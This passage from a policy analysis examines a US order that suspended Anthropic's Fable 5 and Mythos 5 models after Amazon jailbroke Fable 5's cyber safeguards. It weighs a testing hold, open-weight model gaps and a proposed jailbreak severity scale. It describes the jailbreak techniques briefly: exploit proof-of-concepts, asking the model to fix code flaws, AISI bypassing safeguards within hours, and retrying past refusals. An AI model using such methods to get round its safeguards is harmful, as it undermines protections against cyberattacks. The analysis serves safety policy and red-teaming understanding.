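On June 14 a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, published an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. The letter had over 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers.

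In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Stamos distinguished what Amazon had got Fable 5 to do from what Mythos 5 can do. Amazon had got Fable 5 to produce a proof of concept, which is code showing that a flaw is real. Attackers can build on such code, but defenders also need it to understand what they are fixing. Mythos 5 can do much more, searching an enormous program for unknown flaws and combining them into a complete attack. According to Stamos, Amazon did not claim to have got Fable 5 to do that.

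The letter had critics even among opponents of the order. SC Media reports that the security specialist Davi Ottenheimer, who opposed the export controls, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, said the letter's statements contradicted each other and that most defenders couldn't use Mythos anyway.

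The letter's two main claims are in tension. If attackers could easily replace Fable 5 with GPT-5.5, so could defenders, at least for the kind of work in Amazon's report. Fable 5's filters already blocked much other security work. The claim about defenders is more convincing for Mythos 5, because Glasswing members were using Mythos models to fix important software and nothing else was as good at it. As far as anyone knows, attackers lost little by comparison, since Anthropic's later misuse report found no malicious cyber activity on either family of models.

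### What the finding showed

Amazon's researchers showed that Fable 5's filters could fail. Showing that the failure was dangerous also required comparing the results with what people could do without Fable 5. Officials could have given the same tasks to other public models to see whether the jailbreak added anything. They could also have tested the jailbroken Fable 5 on tasks that only Mythos 5 could do, to check Sacks's claim that the barrier between the two had fallen. Officials did not publicly indicate that they had done either before issuing the order. The first comparison need not have taken long, because Anthropic said that same evening that it had already checked the results against GPT-5.5.

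Officials could answer that the jailbreak mattered as evidence about the filters, regardless of which flaws Amazon found, because someone who gets past the filters once may get further next time. That worry is reasonable, but Amazon's finding supports it only modestly. Anthropic had deliberately set the filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. By Anthropic's account, Amazon had got only into this safety margin.

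Anthropic's own documentation for Fable 5 contained better evidence for the officials' worry. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that the documentation described a jailbreak by the UK's AISI. AISI's testers got past the safeguards in single exchanges within hours, and within days extended the method to longer tasks in which the model works as an agent. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a *universal* jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. If officials thought any serious weakness in the safeguards was unacceptable, they had grounds to object before June 9.

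Anthropic warned that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no company could release a new model. That is probably true, since nobody knows how to make a model impossible to jailbreak. But an official told Axios that the administration was concerned only with models at or above the level of Mythos. A rule limited to such models would not stop all releases, but it would require officials to show that a jailbreak gave people abilities at that level, which Amazon's finding did not show.

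### The order as a hold for testing

The order is easier to defend as a short hold while someone checked how serious the jailbreak was. Suppose, with invented figures, that there was a 10% chance the jailbreak gave the public the full abilities of Mythos, and that if it did, attackers would cause $100 million of damage for every day Fable 5 stayed online. Suppose also that keeping the models offline cost $5 million a day. Each day offline would then prevent $10 million of damage on average, twice what it cost, and a hold would be worthwhile at any probability above 5%. Officials would have needed only a reasonable suspicion that the jailbreak was dangerous and a way to resolve it, rather than proof.

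Uncertainty justifies a hold only until it is resolved. If tests took three days and showed that the jailbreak was harmless, the other 15 days of the suspension would cost $75 million and prevent no harm. A good hold therefore has a deadline and a stated test, and covers only the system in doubt.

By that standard the order was badly designed. Lutnick's letter did not give Anthropic specific details of the security concern. Sacks offered fixing the jailbreak as a way out, but a company can do that without anyone establishing whether the jailbreak mattered. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials also demanded safeguards that nobody could bypass, which no developer can supply.

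The order was also poorly targeted. Mythos 5's approved users already had most of the abilities that a jailbreak of Fable 5 was supposed to unlock, so suspending Mythos 5 made sense only because of the separate worry about foreign access. The order applied only to foreign nationals, so if Anthropic had been able to check nationality, an American criminal could have kept using the jailbreak. Asking Anthropic to block the technique, and taking Fable 5 offline for a few days if it couldn't, would have addressed the stated concern more directly.

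Still, judging the order only by what Anthropic reported on June 30 would be unfair. Officials had to decide quickly, and several companies were telling them that something was wrong. The model also had an alarming reputation, which Anthropic had done much to create. Acting on June 12 is easier to justify than keeping Fable 5 offline until the end of the month.

### When attackers can use another model

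How much harm the order could prevent depended on whether attackers could switch to another model, which depended on what the jailbreak unlocked. If it unlocked only the work described in Amazon's report, attackers had many alternatives, including open-weight models that no government can recall. If it unlocked everything Mythos 5 can do, they had no alternatives, and the order could have prevented a lot of harm.

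AISI's July 2026 estimate that open-weight models were four to seven months behind came mainly from testing GLM-5.2, which a Chinese company released on June 16, during the suspension. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In longer simulated attacks, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. For most of 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months.

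The safeguards on these open models barely hindered the testers. DeepSeek V4-Pro, the other model in the study, sometimes refused a task, but the testers got past this by retrying a few times. Open models were also cheap. A long run with GLM-5.2 cost about $46, roughly half as much as one with either Claude model.

If the same gap applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April, an open model with similar abilities would have been due between August and November. AISI cautions against reading its estimate this way, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were unusually large advances and open models may take longer to match them. AISI is also more confident in the results on short tasks than in those from simulated attacks. It thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did little to draw out their full abilities.

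Officials could have known much of this beforehand. On June 4, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* that Andrew Strait of AISI thought open models might be only five to seven months behind. A lead of that length is a reason to withhold the strongest hacking abilities from the public temporarily, but only if defenders can use them in the meantime. The order prevented defenders from doing so for two weeks.

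A suspension may also push users towards models with fewer safeguards. In the interview *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026), Stamos predicted that companies would keep an open-weight model as a backup because the US government could now suspend an American one without warning. The suspension did limited damage because Fable 5 had been out for only a few days and few businesses depended on it yet. Stamos thought that losing an established model such as Opus 4.8 would have caused serious outages around the world.

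### Scoring the jailbreak

When the order came, governments and companies had no agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) explains that the model for it is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate flaws in software. The scale has four criteria:

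- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes someone beyond existing tools, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different kinds of attack it helps with.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily other people could find or obtain it.

The table scores Amazon's finding from 0 (no concern) to 3 (severe), once using Anthropic's account of the facts and once using the officials' account. The scores are illustrative and don't come from Anthropic's draft.

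| Criterion | Anthropic's account | Officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models do the same | 3: full Mythos abilities |
| Breadth | 1: finding flaws, and one demonstration | 3: most kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | 2 | 2 |
| Discoverability | 2 | 2 |
| Total out of 12 | 5 | 10 |

The last two criteria get the same middling scores in both columns because the evidence on them is mixed. In its defence, Anthropic described the technique as little more than asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. This makes both scores worse, because it suggests that other people could easily find the technique. But Moussouris described a process with several stages, and turning a demonstration on a known flaw into a real attack would take more work.

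A total of 5 out of 12 seems too high for a jailbreak that adds nothing to what people can already do. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0 on Anthropic's account and 36 out of 81 on the officials'. Multiplying makes more sense for capability gain, because a useless jailbreak stays useless however many people know about it. Anthropic's June 30 outline doesn't specify how to combine the criteria, and the choice could decide whether a borderline case triggers an emergency.

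The scale would not have settled the dispute on June 12, because the two sides disagreed about the facts that determine the first two scores, but it would have made clear which tests to run. Like other measures of marginal risk, it gives lower scores as other companies release more dangerous models. The companies drafting it also have an interest in low scores for their own products.

CNAS proposes a similar scale for government use. It adds a criterion called depth, which measures whether a jailbreak works only for a single question or throughout a long task that the model carries out alone. This is useful because an agent that stays jailbroken for hours could do far more damage than one that answers a single forbidden question. Amazon's finding would probably score low to middling on depth, because the known results involved individual flaws and not a long attack.

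### Changes to US procedure

The executive order gave the agencies until August 1 to design the voluntary scheme, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). By the start of July, the government was already influencing releases through requests to individual companies. Anthropic had promised the government earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, staff to help its testers, and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request, though its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the process wasn't "optimal".

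All of this was formally voluntary, but a company that had seen Anthropic lose its best models in an evening would find such a request hard to refuse. One person familiar with the matter told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", which the executive order said it would not create. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thought the export-control letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers behind it were not designed for AI systems that the public uses online. The settlement did not resolve whether the letter was legal. Anthropic has said that it wants a law that lets the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process.

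Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under President George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but criticised "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". In CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, he says the Biden administration's proposed rules were better because, though flawed, they were at least predictable.

A 30-day window before release might not have prevented the crisis. Anthropic says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before release, and Amazon's report still reached officials two days after the launch. CNAS wants CAISI and the NSA to run a permanent process for handling jailbreaks reported after release. Officials would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on other companies' models, rate its severity and choose a proportionate response, from a small fix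 to cutting off public access. This process would have provided the comparison with other companies' models that was missing on June 12.
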